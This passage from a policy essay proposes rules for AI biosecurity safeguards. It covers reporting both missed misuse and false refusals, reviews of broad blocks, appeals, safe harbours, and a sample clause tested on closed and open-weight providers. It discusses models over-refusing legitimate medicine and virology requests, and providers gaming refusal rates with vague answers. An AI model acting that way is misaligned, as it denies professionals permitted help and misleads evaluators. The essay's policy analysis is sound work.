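If providers reported false-positive rates separately for each specialty, regulators could see problems that don't show up in an average. Hospitals could also use these rates to choose between models, so a provider whose model blocked too many legitimate medical requests would risk losing sales.

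The same evaluator should send both harmful and harmless requests to the same version of the model, to measure how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones are blocked. A regulator that sees only the first number will always ask for a stricter filter.

*Review dates.* A broad restriction tends to stay in place because nobody has to defend it. Government emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a provisional order lasts about 45 days, and a final order, which the government can renew, lasts up to 90. A provider's own block on a whole subject could run for longer before the provider must give reasons for keeping it.

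A professional whom a provider turns away usually has nobody to appeal to. A proposal in Lawfare for a self-regulatory industry body offers a possible model. A company could appeal the body's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The proposal concerns developers, but blocked scientists could use a shorter process, with a panel that includes someone who has worked in a high-security laboratory.

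*Safe harbours for providers.* A safe harbour protects a provider from penalties if it meets stated conditions. Ball has proposed a version in which private bodies oversee developers. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that the government would periodically review those bodies' licences, and that Ball sees the scheme as transitional. CSET and Papadatos both expected the EU's Code to give signatories a "presumption of conformity" with the law, but the 2026 amendment ruled that out, so signatories have less protection than either expected. Any safe harbour should depend on the rates of both missed misuse and blocked legitimate use, because rewarding only a low miss rate would give providers another reason to block.

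*Safe harbours for researchers.* Researchers who measure over-refusal have to send a model hundreds of alarming questions, and may lose their accounts for it. The *California Report* notes that companies' terms often prohibit such research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection in March 2024.

### Objections to these corrections

The App Association, which represents small developers, complained that a draft of the Code promised flexibility in its preamble but held small firms to much the same standards as large ones in its operative text. The final text lets small firms give less detail in their model reports. Testing for over-refusal would add to their work, since specialists have to write the questions. A regulator could pay for one set of questions for all providers to use, so that small firms would only have to pay to run the test.

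A provider could game its false-positive rate by answering everything vaguely or by choosing easy questions. Outside evaluators with secret, changing questions would make this harder, as would scoring finished tasks. The provider also shouldn't decide for itself whether the rule applies. The *California Report* cites an earlier New York AI rule as a warning that companies left to make that decision may conclude they are exempt.

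Detailed figures could help attackers, which is a reason to publish rates only for whole fields. The *California Report* similarly says that general facts about risks can be public, but that specific weaknesses should go first to the people who can fix them.

I expect a biosecurity official's strongest objection would be that these obligations could weaken protection, and this objection does rule out some designs. A legal ceiling on false positives could force a provider to loosen a safeguard that was working. A duty to report and justify false positives would not, but companies might still compete on leniency if the published rates were used to rank them. Publishing the miss rate next to the false-positive rate would at least reveal when they did.

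### An illustrative clause

The text below is an illustration. It comes from no law or bill, and its figures are placeholders.

> **Help with biological weapons**
>
> 1. *Coverage.* This clause applies to a provider that spends more than €1 billion a year on developing general-purpose models. The authority may also designate a smaller provider if it has evidence that one of the provider's models has serious capabilities in this field.
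> 2. *Testing.* Before release, and every six months afterwards, an independent evaluator tests whether the model gives people substantial help towards a biological weapon, beyond what they could get without AI.
> 3. *Mitigation.* If it does, the provider reduces that help to a level that it has justified to the authority in advance. The provider chooses the method, but if two methods protect about equally well, it uses the one that burdens legitimate users less.
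> 4. *Both errors.* The evaluator reports how many harmful test requests the model helps with and how many harmless ones it refuses, with separate figures for medicine, vaccine research, virology and teaching. The authority publishes the rates but not the test requests.
> 5. *Broad restrictions.* A provider that restricts a whole field reviews the restriction every six months. It may keep the restriction if it shows the authority why no narrower method would protect about as well.
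> 6. *Appeals.* A provider that denies access to a professional gives reasons within ten working days. The professional may ask an independent panel to review the decision.
> 7. *Safe harbour.* The authority does not fine a provider that has complied with paragraphs 2 to 6 merely because a harmful request got through.

### Testing the clause on a closed provider

A large company might launch a model in June with a block on nearly all biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Paragraph 3 allows this because no precise classifier is ready. Under paragraph 4, the evaluator would find few misses and a very high refusal rate in virology.

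The first review falls in December. Anthropic narrowed its block within about two months, so the clause would not have helped patients and students any further. Virologists would gain more, because the company would have to explain why they still couldn't use the public model. It might reasonably answer that verified access is the narrower method. A European virologist who didn't qualify for that access could then appeal, but the panel couldn't help her if US export policy was the obstacle.

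The phrase "about equally well" is too vague. Suppose the broad block misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 and a narrower one misses 3. On a test the size of BioTIER, with 398 restricted questions, the evaluator would expect 0.4 misses from the broad block and 1.2 from the narrower one, and couldn't tell them apart. Telling them apart reliably would take several thousand questions for each. The authority therefore has to say how large a difference it will tolerate and how sure it wants to be. Otherwise the provider will always be able to argue that the narrower method isn't proven.

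### Testing the clause on an open-weight provider

A provider that publishes its model's parameters shows up two mistakes in the draft.

Under paragraph 2, the evaluator tests the model as released, but a user can retrain it. The evaluator should test it "after reasonable attempts to restore removed knowledge", which would reveal the weakness of most unlearning methods and some filters. If every method fails, the provider's only option under paragraph 3 is to keep the parameters private and offer the model from its own servers. This restriction is heavy, but it would meet the necessity test because nothing narrower works.

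Paragraph 4 covers refusals, but a model with filtered training data may give a wrong answer instead of refusing, and that answer would count as help under the draft. The paragraph should also cover harmless requests that the model "answers worse than a comparable model without the measure". A comparable model will often be hard to find, and the evaluator may have to use a pair of smaller models trained for the purpose.

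Other paragraphs become much less effective. A review after six months can change only the next release, so nearly everything depends on the tests before publication. Users have no accounts whose restriction they could appeal, unless the provider also hosts a fuller version for vetted laboratories.

The safe harbour needs the most thought, because a closed provider that learns of a miss can repair its classifier the same week, whereas an open-weight provider can't repair what it has already released. Removing the protection for open-weight providers would discourage open releases, including harmless ones. A fairer rule would protect them if the model passed the retraining tests, with a larger budget for the simulated attacker than a closed model would face.
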